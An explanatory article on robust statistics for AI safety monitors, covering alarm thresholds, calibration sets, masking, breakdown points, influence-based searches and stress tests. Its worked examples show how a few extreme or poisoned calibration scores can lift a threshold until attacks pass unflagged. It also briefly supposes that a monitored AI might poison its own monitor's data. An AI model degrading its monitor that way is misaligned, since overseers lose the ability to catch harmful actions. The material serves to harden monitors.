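# Robust statistics for AI safety monitors: keeping single outliers from deciding thresholds, calibration and reported results

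## What a monitor does with its scores, and how one extreme score can change a decision

An AI safety monitor is a system that scores an AI's inputs, outputs or internal activity for signs of danger. AI companies run monitors on their customers' conversations to find people who want help with a cyberattack or a weapon, and on their own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by calling programs and tools) to find unauthorised actions. A score is the number a monitor gives to one item, such as a message, an action or a whole conversation. Here, a higher score means the item is more suspicious.

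Robust statistics is the branch of statistics that develops estimates that stay roughly right when a small part of the data is wrong, extreme or from a different source. Much of it dates from the 1960s. It matters for monitors because operators compute thresholds and published results from samples of scores, and with some of the most familiar formulas, a single extreme score can change the result a lot.

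### One item's path through a monitor

A monitor often scores an exchange between a user and a chatbot piece by piece. A probe, for instance, is a small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity as it writes and gives a number for every token (a word or part of a word). Pooling then combines these numbers into one score for the whole exchange. An outlier, meaning a score far from most of the others, can already distort the result at this step. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filter against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers warn that one token with a spuriously high value could cause an entire exchange to be flagged, so they trained their probe on averages over 16 tokens.

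The monitor then compares the score with the alarm threshold and raises an alarm if the score is higher. Many systems use two boundaries that divide the scores into three monitoring zones: low scores pass, high scores lead to a block, and scores in the middle go to a larger model or a person for a check that takes more time or compute. Engineers call this a cascade.

The main reason for a middle zone is cost. *StepShield* (2026), a study of monitoring for agents, uses a free set of fixed text rules to decide every step that they score at a confidence of at most 0.40 or at least 0.80. A language model judges the rest at \$0.0003 a step. On the study's test set, 25.8% of steps fell in between, so a thousand steps cost about 8 cents, compared with 30 cents if the model judged them all. That share rose only from 25.1% to 26.9% as the rate of rogue behaviour rose from 1% to 20%. Most steps in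 the middle zone are harmless, so harmless activity accounts for most of the cost.

Real cascades vary in how many zones they have. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses all three, while Anthropic's probe only passes or escalates. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system in the background on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the combined score of the two was high enough for a refusal in 0.05% of the traffic. Fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges would therefore have been refused. The first threshold can be set to escalate readily because a mistaken escalation only uses computing time, and the user never notices it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain for the company's internal agents, from probes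 through a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation to a human response.

The thresholds can apply to different kinds of items. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which studies agents that leak secrets, proposes a lenient threshold for each call and a strict one for the whole episode. Crossing the first sends the call to a reviewer, and crossing the second halts the agent. The reviewer should have information that the first monitor lacked, because in the study's tests a second check on the same input added little.

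Finally the item enters the summary figures. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that raise an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of harmful items that do. Neither means much without the other, since a threshold of zero detects everything. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, give both. They had Claude, Anthropic's model, assess each of its own conversations after responding. At a false alarm rate of 1%, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. (The yardstick there is another classifier's verdict, so the 78% inherits whatever that classifier gets wrong.)

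### Where the threshold comes from

Operators of a new monitor need a calibration set to tell whether a score of 0.30 is worrying. The set consists of scored examples that are meant to be harmless, and operators compute the threshold from it. One way is to pick a false alarm rate and set the threshold at the score that this share of the examples exceeds. *Escalate or Close* (2026), on the triage of web attacks, did this for a cascade with a target of 5%. The cascade escalated between 4.2% and 5.5% of fresh harmless traffic, which is close to the target.

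In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026), a monitor with a 5% false-alarm target produced 14.06% false alarms. The threshold came from a filtered set of 393 honest rounds of communication between agents, while the 14.06% rate came from a full stream of 1,024 rounds. A threshold carries over only to traffic that resembles the calibration set. *Pre-Crime for Agents* adds that the operator needs to calibrate on harmless episodes the monitor did not see in training.

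Another common rule takes the mean of the calibration scores and adds three standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their mean, and in a bell-shaped distribution only about one value in 700 lies more than three of them above it. The rule looks careful. Here are ten calibration scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.95

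Nine of the ten scores are close together, and the tenth is an outlier. The results below show the threshold computed without the tenth score and then with it.

| | First nine scores | All ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.043 | 0.134 |
| Standard deviation | 0.016 | 0.287 |
| Threshold (mean + 3 standard deviations) | 0.091 | 0.995 |
| Does 0.95 raise an alarm? | Yes | No |

One score has multiplied the standard deviation by 18 and the threshold by 11. The new mean, 0.134, is higher than nine of the ten scores. The outlier itself now lies below the threshold, so an operator who uses that threshold to check the calibration set for unusual scores finds none.

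The extreme score also affects live traffic. Suppose the computed threshold is the lower boundary of a cascade that blocks every item scoring 0.90 or more and gives items between the two boundaries a second look. An item that scores 0.40 gets a second look under the first threshold but passes under the second. The second threshold is also higher than the upper boundary, so the middle zone disappears. If the tenth score had been 1.00, the threshold would have been 1.05, which no item on a scale from 0 to 1 could exceed.

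### Masking

Statisticians call this effect masking. Outliers distort an estimate so much that it can no longer be used to detect them. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives an example with five measurements of a length, all near 6.3 until one is misrecorded as 63.1. The error raises the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41, so the faulty value lies only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, hardly more than the 1.41 of the most distant value in the correct data.

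The 1.79 in the example is the maximum for any five values, because none of n values can lie more than (n−1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. If n−1 of the values are zero and the other is a positive number x, the mean is x/n, so the outlier lies x(n−1)/n above it. The standard deviation (with the usual division by n−1) is x/√n. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives (n−1)/√n, whatever the size of x. Any spread among the other values increases the standard deviation and lowers the ratio.

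For ten values the limit is 2.85 standard deviations, and the 0.95 in the running example lies at 2.84. A rule that flags scores at least three standard deviations from the mean can therefore never flag any of ten scores, however extreme. It can flag one only if there are at least eleven scores, and with eleven the limit is only 3.02.

Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, studied data from more than 600,000 disk drives, where an unusually busy disk can be a sign of trouble. The system scored each disk against its group of 14, and no score exceeded 3.474 standard deviations. The team that supplied the data attributed this limit to a physical constraint, but it came from the group size, because the highest possible score in a group of 14 is 13/√14, or 3.474.

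Chamness and Traylor also extend the limit to several outliers. With k equal outliers it becomes √((n−1)(n−k)/(nk)), which shrinks quickly as k grows. Two equal outliers among ten scores can lie at most 1.90 standard deviations from the mean. A three-standard-deviation rule needs at least 21 scores to flag two equal outliers, and at least 51 to flag five. By the same formula, if a tenth of the scores share one extreme value, the rule misses all of them, however large the set is.

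Most calibration sets hold far more than ten scores, so a lone outlier will usually stand out, but it still moves the threshold. Adding one score of 0.95 to 999 harmless scores with the same mean and spread as the nine above raises the threshold from 0.09 to 0.14. The outlier raises an alarm, as it should, but every item scoring between 0.09 and 0.14 now passes without the second look it would have received.

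### Three kinds of outlier

How an operator should respond to the 0.95 depends on where it came from, and there are broadly three possibilities.

An extreme score may be an error, such as a default value left behind when a scoring call timed out, or the result of a program misreading the monitor's reply. An error carries no information about how suspicious harmless items look, so the operator should correct the score or remove it from the calibration set. On live traffic, however, nobody has checked an item that lacks a valid score. *HydroJEV* (2026), a system that screens water networks for cyberattacks and faults, sensibly sends every failed call to the scoring model to review instead of counting it as harmless.

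The 0.95 may instead belong to a rare kind of harmless item, such as a security teacher's question that reads like an attacker's. That score should stay in the calibration set, because harmless traffic contains items like it and deleting them makes the false alarm rate look lower than it will be. But it should not determine the threshold alone. *SilentCall* (2026) tests a monitor on agents with hidden malicious behaviour. Every malicious command scored 0.9969 to four decimals, and one legitimate command scored 0.9975. To avoid any false alarms in that data, an operator would have to set the threshold at 0.9975 or above, and would then catch no attacks. *SilentCall* gives 0.99 as the defensible setting, on the grounds that anything much tighter is fitted to a single example.

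The third possibility is a real attack in data that everyone assumed was harmless. This can easily happen when the calibration set comes from ordinary logs, since nobody reads every conversation in them. The attack doesn't belong in that set, because leaving it there raises the threshold that the next attack must exceed to be flagged. It belongs instead among the harmful examples the operator uses to measure the detection rate, and someone has to investigate it.

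Statisticians have long warned against assuming that outliers are errors. In Rousseeuw and Hubert's example, four giant stars in a cluster of 47 tilt a fitted line the wrong way. The measurements are correct, but the giants belong to a different population from the other stars.

Somebody has to open the item to find out whether the 0.95 was an error, an attack or a rare harmless item, because the score alone doesn't show which. If it was an error or an attack, a threshold of 0.09 is about right. If it was a rare harmless item, that threshold will cause false alarms the operator hasn't planned for, and ten scores are far too few to estimate how many.

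### Contamination and the breakdown point

Contamination is the share of a data set that comes from outside the population the data is meant to represent. In the running example, contamination is 10% if the 0.95 is an error or an attack, but zero if it is a rare harmless case, even though the scores are the same. Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, notes that the causes range from a curator's mistake to deliberate poisoning of the data. A user or, conceivably, the monitored AI might poison a monitor's data.

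Statisticians compare how much contamination estimates can tolerate by their breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that must be changed to push an estimate arbitrarily far. Changing one value out of n can move the mean by any amount, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which is the lowest possible and close to zero for a large set. The standard deviation is just as fragile, and so is any threshold computed from the two.

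The median, the middle value of the sorted data, is at the other extreme, because about half of the data must change to push it arbitrarily far. No sensible estimate can do better, because once false values outnumber true ones, there is no way to tell them apart. In the running example, the 0.95 moves the median only from 0.04 to 0.045. The median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread built from medians, has the same breakdown point as the median.

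For monitors whose scores stop at 1, no single score can send the mean to infinity, so "arbitrarily far" is better read as far enough to make the estimate useless. A threshold of 0.995, for example, is close to having no threshold. The breakdown point also doesn't distinguish between kinds of outlier. The median would move by the same small amount whether the 0.95 came from a timeout or was the first trace of an attack.

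## Measuring how far a few scores can move a decision

An operator most needs to know how many scores it would take to move a threshold far enough to change how some item is treated. The classical breakdown point doesn't measure this. The diagnostics below do, in order of increasing thoroughness. Most take seconds, so it makes sense to run them twice, once on the calibration set before choosing an estimator and again on the finished pipeline, where a cleaning step or a second threshold may have changed the result.

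### Leaving out one score at a time

Leave-one-out, also called the jackknife, needs almost no theory. The operator removes one score from the calibration set, recomputes the threshold, puts the score back, and repeats this for each remaining score. Ranking the scores by how much the threshold changed shows which ones affect it most.

In the running example, leaving out the 0.95 lowers the threshold by 0.90, from 0.995 to 0.091. Leaving out any one of the other nine scores raises it by about 0.06, to 1.05, because fewer ordinary scores remain to dilute the outlier. The 0.95 therefore has 16 times the influence of the next most influential score. Recording changed decisions as well as changed thresholds is helpful. The item scoring 0.40 moves from below the threshold to above it only when the 0.95 is left out.

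Some score always comes first in a ranking by influence, so coming first is little evidence that a score's influence is unusually large. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, developed a test for linear regression of whether the largest influence is bigger than ordinary sampling would produce. They set the suspect points aside, split the remaining data into blocks, find the largest influence in each block and fit a distribution to these maxima. The suspect points' influence is excessive if that distribution would rarely produce one as large. When the data have heavy tails, a few points can have an enormous influence by chance alone. The theorems don't cover alarm thresholds, but an operator with a few thousand scores could borrow the idea of comparing an influence with block maxima.

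Leave-one-out can miss influential scores in two ways. The first is that one outlier can hide another's effect. Suppose the calibration set gains a second score of 0.95, for eleven scores in total. The threshold is now 1.31. Removing either high score lowers it to 0.995, which is still above both of them, and only removing both brings it back to 0.091. The two separate changes add up to 0.63, about half of the joint change of 1.22. The problem would be worse if the threshold were the largest calibration score, because removing either 0.95 would then change nothing. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) distinguishes joint influence, where points matter much more together than singly, from masking, where a point's effect appears only after others are removed.

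The other weakness of leave-one-out is that it tests only the scores already in the set, so it can miss a fragile rule when the set contains no outliers. With the nine ordinary scores alone, leaving out the 0.07 changes the threshold most, by only 0.012, so the threshold looks stable. But if one score of 0.02 became 1.00, the threshold would jump from 0.091 to 1.11.

### The influence function

To find out what a score that isn't in the data would do, statisticians use the influence function, which Frank Hampel introduced in 1974. Let F be the distribution of the scores and T(F) the estimate computed from it. Now mix in a small share ε of scores that all have the value x, and see how much the estimate changes per unit of ε:

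IF(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + ε at x) − T(F)] / ε

One additional score among n makes up a share of roughly 1/n, so it changes the estimate by about IF(x)/n.

If the original distribution has mean μ, the mixture has mean (1 − ε)μ + εx = μ + ε(x − μ). The influence of x on the mean is therefore x − μ, which grows without limit as x increases.

A quantile q_p is the value that a share p of the scores does not exceed. The median is the quantile with p = 0.5, and an operator who wants 1% false alarms sets the threshold at the quantile with p = 0.99. *Conformalized Unconditional Quantile Regression* (2023) derives its influence from the fact that the quantile of the mixture must still have a share p at or below it:

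(1 − ε)F(q) + ε·1[x ≤ q] = p

The bracket 1[x ≤ q] equals 1 if x lies at or below q and 0 otherwise. Differentiating at ε = 0 and solving for the change in q gives

IF(x) = (p − 1[x ≤ q_p]) / f(q_p)

where f(q_p) is the density, which measures how tightly the scores crowd around the quantile. This influence has only two possible values, one for scores above the quantile and one for scores below it. A score far above the quantile moves it no more than a score just above it does, which is why textbooks call the influence bounded.

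The bound can still be large in the tail, because the formula divides by the density, which is small there. Suppose harmless scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.04, so that most are low and a few are much higher. This distribution allows scores above 1, but so rarely that it makes no difference here. The next table gives the approximate effect of adding one score to a calibration set of about 1,000.

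| Estimate | Value | Change from one score of 0.20 | Change from one score of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.040 | +0.00016 | +0.00091 |
| Median | 0.028 | +0.00004 | +0.00004 |
| 99% quantile | 0.184 | +0.0040 | +0.0040 |

The 99% quantile moves 99 times as far as the median. For a score of 0.95, it also moves about four times as far as the mean, even though the mean has unbounded influence and the quantile does not. Bounded influence is therefore a poor reason to trust a threshold in the far tail until someone has calculated the bound.

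The influence function is also accurate only when the share of extreme scores is very small. For the 99.9% quantile of the same scores, the formula predicts that one extreme score in a thousand would change the quantile by 0.04. But the quantile would jump to the extreme score itself, because that score alone makes up the entire 0.1% above the threshold. This limitation matters most for thresholds with a low false alarm rate.

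### What a scale from 0 to 1 protects

If every score lies between 0 and 1, changing one score changes the sum by at most 1, so changing m of n scores moves the mean by at most m/n. For example, changing five scores in a thousand moves the mean by at most 0.005, whether the changes are accidental or deliberate.

An outlier can move the standard deviation much more than the mean, because the standard deviation depends on squared distances. If one of 1,000 zero scores changes to 1.00, the mean rises from 0 to 0.001 and the standard deviation from 0 to 0.032. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean then rises from 0 to 0.096, 96 times as much as the mean. If a share ε of scores is extreme, the mean shifts in proportion to ε and the standard deviation in proportion to √ε, which is far larger when ε is small.

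Many monitors compute a logit before they compute a score between 0 and 1. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). It is 0 at a probability of 0.5 and 2.9 at 0.95, and it has no upper or lower limit. Operators sometimes average logits because they separate confident scores more finely, but the m/n limit does not apply to that average. The nine ordinary scores have a mean logit of −3.16. Adding one item with a logit of 50, perhaps from a numerical fault, raises the mean to 2.16, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90. If the logits are converted to probabilities before averaging, the same item counts as 1.00 and the mean is only 0.14.

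Logits have outliers at the low end too. Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.000000000001 are almost equal, but their logits are −3.9 and −27.6. Clipping the logits to a fixed range before averaging restores a limit on how far a few values can move the mean. Changing m of the n values then moves it by at most m/n times the width of the range.

### How many scores for how large a shift

*The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) replaces "arbitrarily far" in the definition of the classical breakdown point with a distance that the user chooses. The "threshold" in the title is this distance, not an alarm threshold. For an estimate θ computed from n observations, the user chooses a shift η that would matter in practice. The threshold breakdown point is the smallest share m/n of the observations that someone would have to change, each to any value, to move θ by at least η. As η goes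 to infinity, this becomes the classical breakdown point.

The m-sensitivity is the largest shift anyone can cause by changing at most m observations. Plotting it against m gives a curve, which is much more informative than the single number of the classical breakdown point. The m-sensitivity also depends on the data. In simulations with 1,000 observations, Ke and Avella Medina found that samples with heavier tails tended to allow larger shifts for the same number of changed points, a difference that the classical breakdown point does not measure.

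For one large family of estimates the calculation is exact. A location M-estimator is the point θ at which the pulls of all observations cancel out:

Σ ψ(xᵢ − θ) = 0

The function ψ says how strongly an observation pulls at a given distance. With ψ(u) = u the result is the mean. Peter Huber's version uses the same pull for nearby observations but caps it at a constant c for distant ones. Suppose an adversary wants to push such an estimate up by η. Their best plan is to take the m smallest observations and move them to infinity, where each pulls with the maximum strength ψ(∞). They succeed if

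Σ over i > m of ψ(x₍ᵢ₎ − θ − η) + m·ψ(∞) ≥ 0

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest observation. A mirror-image condition covers pushing the estimate down, by moving the m largest observations to minus infinity. The threshold breakdown point is the smallest m that satisfies either condition, divided by n.

For the nine ordinary scores, with the cap at c = 0.02, Huber's estimate is 0.0429. Changing one score cannot raise it by 0.01, even if that score goes to infinity. At 0.0529, the changed score pulls the estimate up with a strength of only 0.02, while the other eight pull it down with a combined strength of 0.047. Changing two scores is enough, because their upward pull is 0.04 and the downward pull of the other seven is 0.027. One changed score cannot lower the estimate by 0.01 either, so the threshold breakdown point for a shift of 0.01 is 2/9.

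| Changed scores (m) | Largest shift of Huber's estimate | Largest shift of the mean, scores kept within 0–1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.217 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.324 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.431 |
| 5 | unlimited | 0.537 |

Huber's estimate shifts about 13 to 19 times less than the mean until it breaks down at the fifth bad score, when bad scores outnumber good ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, "unlimited" means as far as the end of the scale. The classical breakdown point of 5/9 describes only the last row. The earlier rows matter more, since a calibration set is far more likely to contain one or two bad scores than a majority of them.

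The same idea works for a yes-or-no decision. Ke and Avella Medina looked at a trial of calcium and blood pressure in 21 men that originally showed no significant effect. Changing one observation could make the result significant at the 5% level, even with estimators that resist outliers, but not at the much stricter 0.1% level. How fragile a decision is therefore depends on both the estimator and how close the data came to the cut-off.

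An alarm threshold usually combines a typical score with a spread, and the exact formula doesn't apply to such a threshold because changing an observation alters both. For estimates that compute a spread first and then use it to scale the pulls, Ke and Avella Medina give upper and lower limits instead. They get one set of limits by moving observations to infinity, and also to the largest or smallest value already in the data. The less extreme replacements are worth trying because an infinite value can inflate the spread, which changes how strongly the other observations pull. They also compute a confidence interval for the m-sensitivity, which has its own sampling error, by recomputing it with random weights on the observations. The interval is useful to an operator with a small calibration set, since another sample of the same traffic would give a different curve.

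### Searching for the worst few scores

So far the adversary has been free to invent scores. Often the more pressing worry is whether a result depends on a handful of scores already in the data. Leave-one-out checks miss the joint influence of several scores, and trying every subset soon becomes impossible. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, note that 400 observations have over a billion subsets of four, so rerunning a one-second analysis without each subset in turn would take 33 years. They propose a shortcut, the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP).

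The analyst starts by giving every observation a weight of 1, so that deleting an observation means setting its weight to 0. The analyst then differentiates the result with respect to each weight. This gives each observation an influence score, which is the rate at which the result changes with that observation's weight. Software can usually compute these scores automatically after a single run of the analysis. Next the analyst chooses a share of the data, such as 1%, and a direction of change. The analyst sorts the scores and picks the observations whose removal should move the result furthest in that direction. The sum of their scores gives the size of the predicted change. Finally, the analyst deletes those observations and reruns the original analysis.

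The last step is essential, as the running example shows. When one score in ten can be dropped, AMIP correctly identifies the 0.95 as the one to remove. But it predicts that the threshold will fall by 0.42, to 0.575, while the exact recalculation gives a fall of 0.90, to 0.091. The prediction is too small because the derivative describes the effect of slightly reducing the weight of the 0.95 while the standard deviation is still inflated, whereas full removal also takes away the inflation. Broderick and colleagues warn that the approximation suits small shares of the data, which one score in ten is not, and does badly near a boundary, such as a variance close to zero.

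Their applications come from economics. In a study of small loans to about 16,500 Mexican households, the estimated effect on profits was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing the one household AMIP identified changed the estimate to +0.40. Removing 15 households changed it to +7.03, with a standard error of 2.55, which is a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction.

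Collecting more data does not remove this sensitivity, because a larger sample shrinks standard errors but not the change from dropping a fixed share of the data. To first order, dropping the most influential 1% of bell-shaped data shifts the mean by about 0.027 standard deviations at any sample size, and for data of any shape the shift is at most about 0.1 standard deviations. A result's sensitivity depends on how large the reported effect is compared with the spread of the data. Trimming outliers may not remove the sensitivity either. When Broderick and colleagues reanalysed a study of cash transfers, they found high sensitivity in the results for which the original researchers had trimmed the largest values.

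#### A reversal is proof, a clean result is not

If the recalculated result has reversed, the analyst has shown that dropping those observations changes the decision, and anyone can check this by deleting the same observations and recalculating. The approximation is used only to choose which observations to drop, so its error doesn't affect the recalculated result. Even if AMIP chose poorly, the worst set of the same size would move the result at least as far. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, rely on this when they recompute a chatbot leaderboard after dropping the votes that AMIP selects.

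If nothing changes, the analyst has learned only that this particular set was harmless. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) show in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* that the search can miss badly. They drew 1,000 points around a line with a slope of −1 and added a single point at one million on both axes, which turned the fitted slope to nearly +1. When they used AMIP to find the worst 0.1% of the data, it chose an ordinary point instead and reported no change of sign. In regression, an influence score multiplies a measure of how unusual a point's position is by the point's distance from the fitted line. The extreme point had pulled the line so close that this distance was almost zero, so a single outlier can mask itself.

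Exact leave-one-out would have caught that point, but not a group of outliers. In another test, Huang and colleagues placed ten outliers close together, which changed the slope from −0.99 to +0.52. AMIP and a method that adds up exact leave-one-out effects both selected a mixture of outliers and ordinary points, and the slope stayed positive when the analysis was repeated without them. A greedy search found all ten outliers. It deletes the most influential point and recomputes everything before looking for the next, so each deletion can expose outliers that were masked. The version that uses exact effects passed all their tests on synthetic and real data.

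Greedy search can fail too. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example with five points in which the most influential single point doesn't belong to the most influential set of three. The search removes that point first and never puts it back, so it misses the set. For regression slopes, they offer an exact method. The effect of deleting a set is a ratio of the deleted points' combined pull on the slope to the remaining spread of the predictor. The algorithm starts with a guess at the largest achievable ratio and uses it to give every point a simple score. It then takes the k highest-scoring points and uses their ratio as the next guess. When the set stops changing, it is provably the most influential set of size k. An operator can use this method when fitting a line through pairs of scores, for instance to convert one monitor's scale to another's.

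The choice of search depends on how the threshold is set. A mean plus three standard deviations is smooth enough for AMIP or the greedy search, but a quantile isn't, because it depends on ranks. In *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023) faced the same problem in genetics, where ranking and cut-offs have no useful derivative, and had to build a separate approximation. A quantile threshold needs no approximation, because deleting the highest scores lowers it most. Shiffman and colleagues also advise using AMIP only with at least a hundred observations, and preferably a thousand or more. For smaller samples, exact leave-one-out is computationally feasible.

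False alarm and detection rates count items above a threshold, so they have no useful derivative either. The practical approach is to search for the scores that move the threshold most, delete them, and recount the alarms on a fixed test set.

### A stress test for the whole pipeline

A real pipeline may convert scores, delete suspicious ones, compute two boundaries and pass the result to another monitor. No formula covers all of these steps, but an operator can put bad scores in at the start and see how the final output changes.

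The test needs a calibration set and two separate test sets that stay unchanged, one harmless and one harmful. The operator replaces 1, 2, 5, 10 and then more calibration scores with chosen values, reruns every step, and records the threshold, the false alarm rate and the detection rate. The chosen values are the highest possible score, the lowest possible score, and a moderately high score that a cleaning step might accept as normal. Each is worth trying on randomly chosen scores and on the lowest scores, because replacing the lowest scores can push an M-estimator up the most.

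The table below applies the test to 1,000 scores with the same mean and spread as the nine ordinary ones. The threshold is three standard deviations above the mean. For illustration, the harmful test items have scores spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.55. Each cell gives the threshold, with the detection rate in brackets.

| Replaced scores | Replaced with 1.00 | Replaced with 0.15 | Replaced with 0 |
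|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.091 (92%) | 0.091 (92%) | 0.091 (92%) |
| 1 | 0.147 (81%) | 0.092 (92%) | 0.091 (92%) |
| 2 | 0.182 (74%) | 0.093 (91%) | 0.091 (92%) |
| 5 | 0.256 (59%) | 0.096 (91%) | 0.091 (92%) |
| 10 | 0.342 (42%) | 0.101 (90%) | 0.092 (92%) |

One bad score in a thousand lowers the detection rate by 11 percentage points, and ten lower it by 50. The false alarm rate also falls. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, it drops from about 0.13% to almost zero with the first score of 1.00. An operator who watched only false alarms would conclude that the monitor had improved.

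The column for low scores is almost pointless on this scale, but it may be the most important one on logits. If we apply the same rule to the logits of 1,000 ordinary scores and replace one with the logit of a probability of 0.000000000001, that single extremely low score widens the standard deviation so much that the alarm threshold rises from a probability of 0.13 to 0.36.

Moderately high scores matter most when the pipeline cleans its data. Suppose it deletes every score more than three standard deviations above the mean and then recomputes the threshold. Ten scores of 1.00 then have no effect, because the first pass removes them. Fifty scores of 0.09 fall just below the cut-off, so they remain and raise the threshold to 0.101. The shift is small, but a check for extreme values won't flag the scores that cause it.

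Such a test gives only a lower bound on the m-sensitivity, because an untried replacement might have a larger effect. As with AMIP, a failure is conclusive, but a pass doesn't rule out sensitivity.

The number of replacements a monitor must withstand depends on how many bad scores the calibration set could plausibly contain. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen items from the set and find no attacks, the true share could still be as high as about 1%, since the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of items read. For a set of 1,000 scores, the test should therefore go up to at least ten replacements. Without such a review, the operator has no basis for assuming a lower figure.

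Before seeing the results, the operator should set a maximum loss of detection and a maximum false alarm rate that the reviewers can handle. Release should wait if replacing any number of scores, up to the number that could plausibly be bad, breaks either limit. Even if both limits hold, release should wait if replacing one score can push a threshold above the highest possible score, eliminate a monitoring zone, or make the monitor miss a known attack in the test set that it caught before. With an allowed loss of five percentage points, the rule in the table fails as soon as one score is replaced with 1.00. More calibration data would reduce the effect of that one score but not of a fixed share of bad scores, so the operator would need to choose a different estimator and repeat the whole test.

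## Estimating a typical score and a normal spread when outliers are present

An operator whose threshold fails the stress test can often still set it at a typical score plus three times a normal spread. The mean and the standard deviation are the weak parts of the rule, and statisticians have had more robust replacements for both for decades.

### The ten scores again

Trimming removes the most extreme values before computing an estimate. A 10% trimmed mean drops the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of the scores. In the running example that means dropping 0.02 and 0.95, and the other eight scores average 0.046. (Some software takes "10%" to mean 5% from each end, so it's worth checking.)

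Winsorizing replaces the most extreme scores with the nearest remaining values instead of dropping them. Here the 0.02 becomes 0.03, the 0.95 becomes 0.07, and the mean of the ten scores becomes 0.047. The median, which is the mean after trimming all but the middle two scores, is 0.045. The trimmed mean, winsorized mean and median are all close to 0.043, the mean of the nine ordinary scores, whereas the mean of all ten original scores is 0.134.

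The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures spread as the median distance of the scores from their own median. The ten scores have a median of 0.045, and their distances from it are 0.005 (four scores), 0.015 (three), 0.025 (two) and 0.905 (one), so the MAD is 0.015. On a bell curve, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so multiplying the MAD by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, makes it comparable with a standard deviation. The scaled MAD here is 0.022.

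| | First nine scores | All ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| MAD | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Scaled MAD | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Threshold (median + 3 scaled MADs) | 0.084 | 0.112 |
| Does 0.95 raise an alarm? | Yes | Yes |

The threshold still rises by a third, from about 0.08 to 0.11. The size of the outlier doesn't affect the increase, because a tenth score of 0.06 would also have given 0.112. The threshold rises this much because there are only ten scores, all rounded to two decimals.

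A robust z-score is a score's distance from the median, divided by the scaled MAD. The score of 0.95 has a robust z-score of 41, while its ordinary z-score was 2.84, below the cutoff of the three-standard-deviation rule. In Rousseeuw and Hubert's example, a misrecorded length has an ordinary z-score of 1.79 and a robust z-score of 1,277.5.

In a larger set, outliers hardly move the median-based threshold. In the stress test, ten scores of 1.00 among a thousand raised the mean-based threshold from 0.091 to 0.342. If the harmless scores follow a bell curve, the same ten scores raise the median-based threshold from 0.091 to 0.092. A hundred such scores raise the median-based threshold to 0.10, but they push the mean-based threshold above 1, so no score can trigger an alarm.

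### Huber's middle way

The median resists outliers by using only the order of the scores, which also throws away information about the ordinary ones. Huber's M-estimator, which caps the pull of distant scores, sits between the mean and the median. In practice, software first divides each score's distance from the centre by a robust spread s, such as the scaled MAD, so the estimate θ solves

Σ ψ((xᵢ − θ)/s) = 0

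Statisticians call ψ the score function, which has nothing to do with a monitor's scores. Huber's is

ψ(u) = u if |u| ≤ c, and ψ(u) = c or −c, by the sign of u, if |u| > c.

A very large c gives the mean, and a c close to zero gives the median. A common choice is 1.345.

The computation starts from the median and repeatedly takes a weighted average, where a score at distance u gets weight 1 if |u| ≤ c and c/|u| otherwise. In the running example, the nine ordinary scores get full weight and the score of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.033. The estimate settles at 0.047 after a couple of rounds.

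With Tukey's bisquare function, a score's pull falls back to zero at a chosen distance from the centre, so a far outlier has no effect on the centre once s is fixed. With the usual cut-off of 4.685 spreads, the estimate is 0.043, the same as the mean of the nine. However, the equation can have more than one solution when the scores form two groups, and the starting value then determines which group the estimate describes.

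### What the protection costs

NIST's *QN SCALE*, a page in the US standards institute's software manual, defines an estimate's efficiency as the lowest variance any estimate could have, divided by that estimate's own variance. An estimate with 50% efficiency needs twice as many scores as one with 100% efficiency to be equally precise. The table shows efficiency and breakdown point for large samples from a normal distribution (the bell curve).

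| Estimate | What it estimates | Breakdown point | Efficiency on normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Centre | 0% | 100% |
| 10% winsorized mean | Centre | 10% | 97% |
| Huber's estimator, c = 1.345 | Centre | 50% | 95% |
| 10% trimmed mean | Centre | 10% | 94% |
| Median | Centre | 50% | 64% |
| Standard deviation | Spread | 0% | 100% |
| Qn | Spread | 50% | 82% |
| Sn | Spread | 50% | 58% |
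| MAD | Spread | 50% | 37% |
| Interquartile range | Spread | 25% | 37% |

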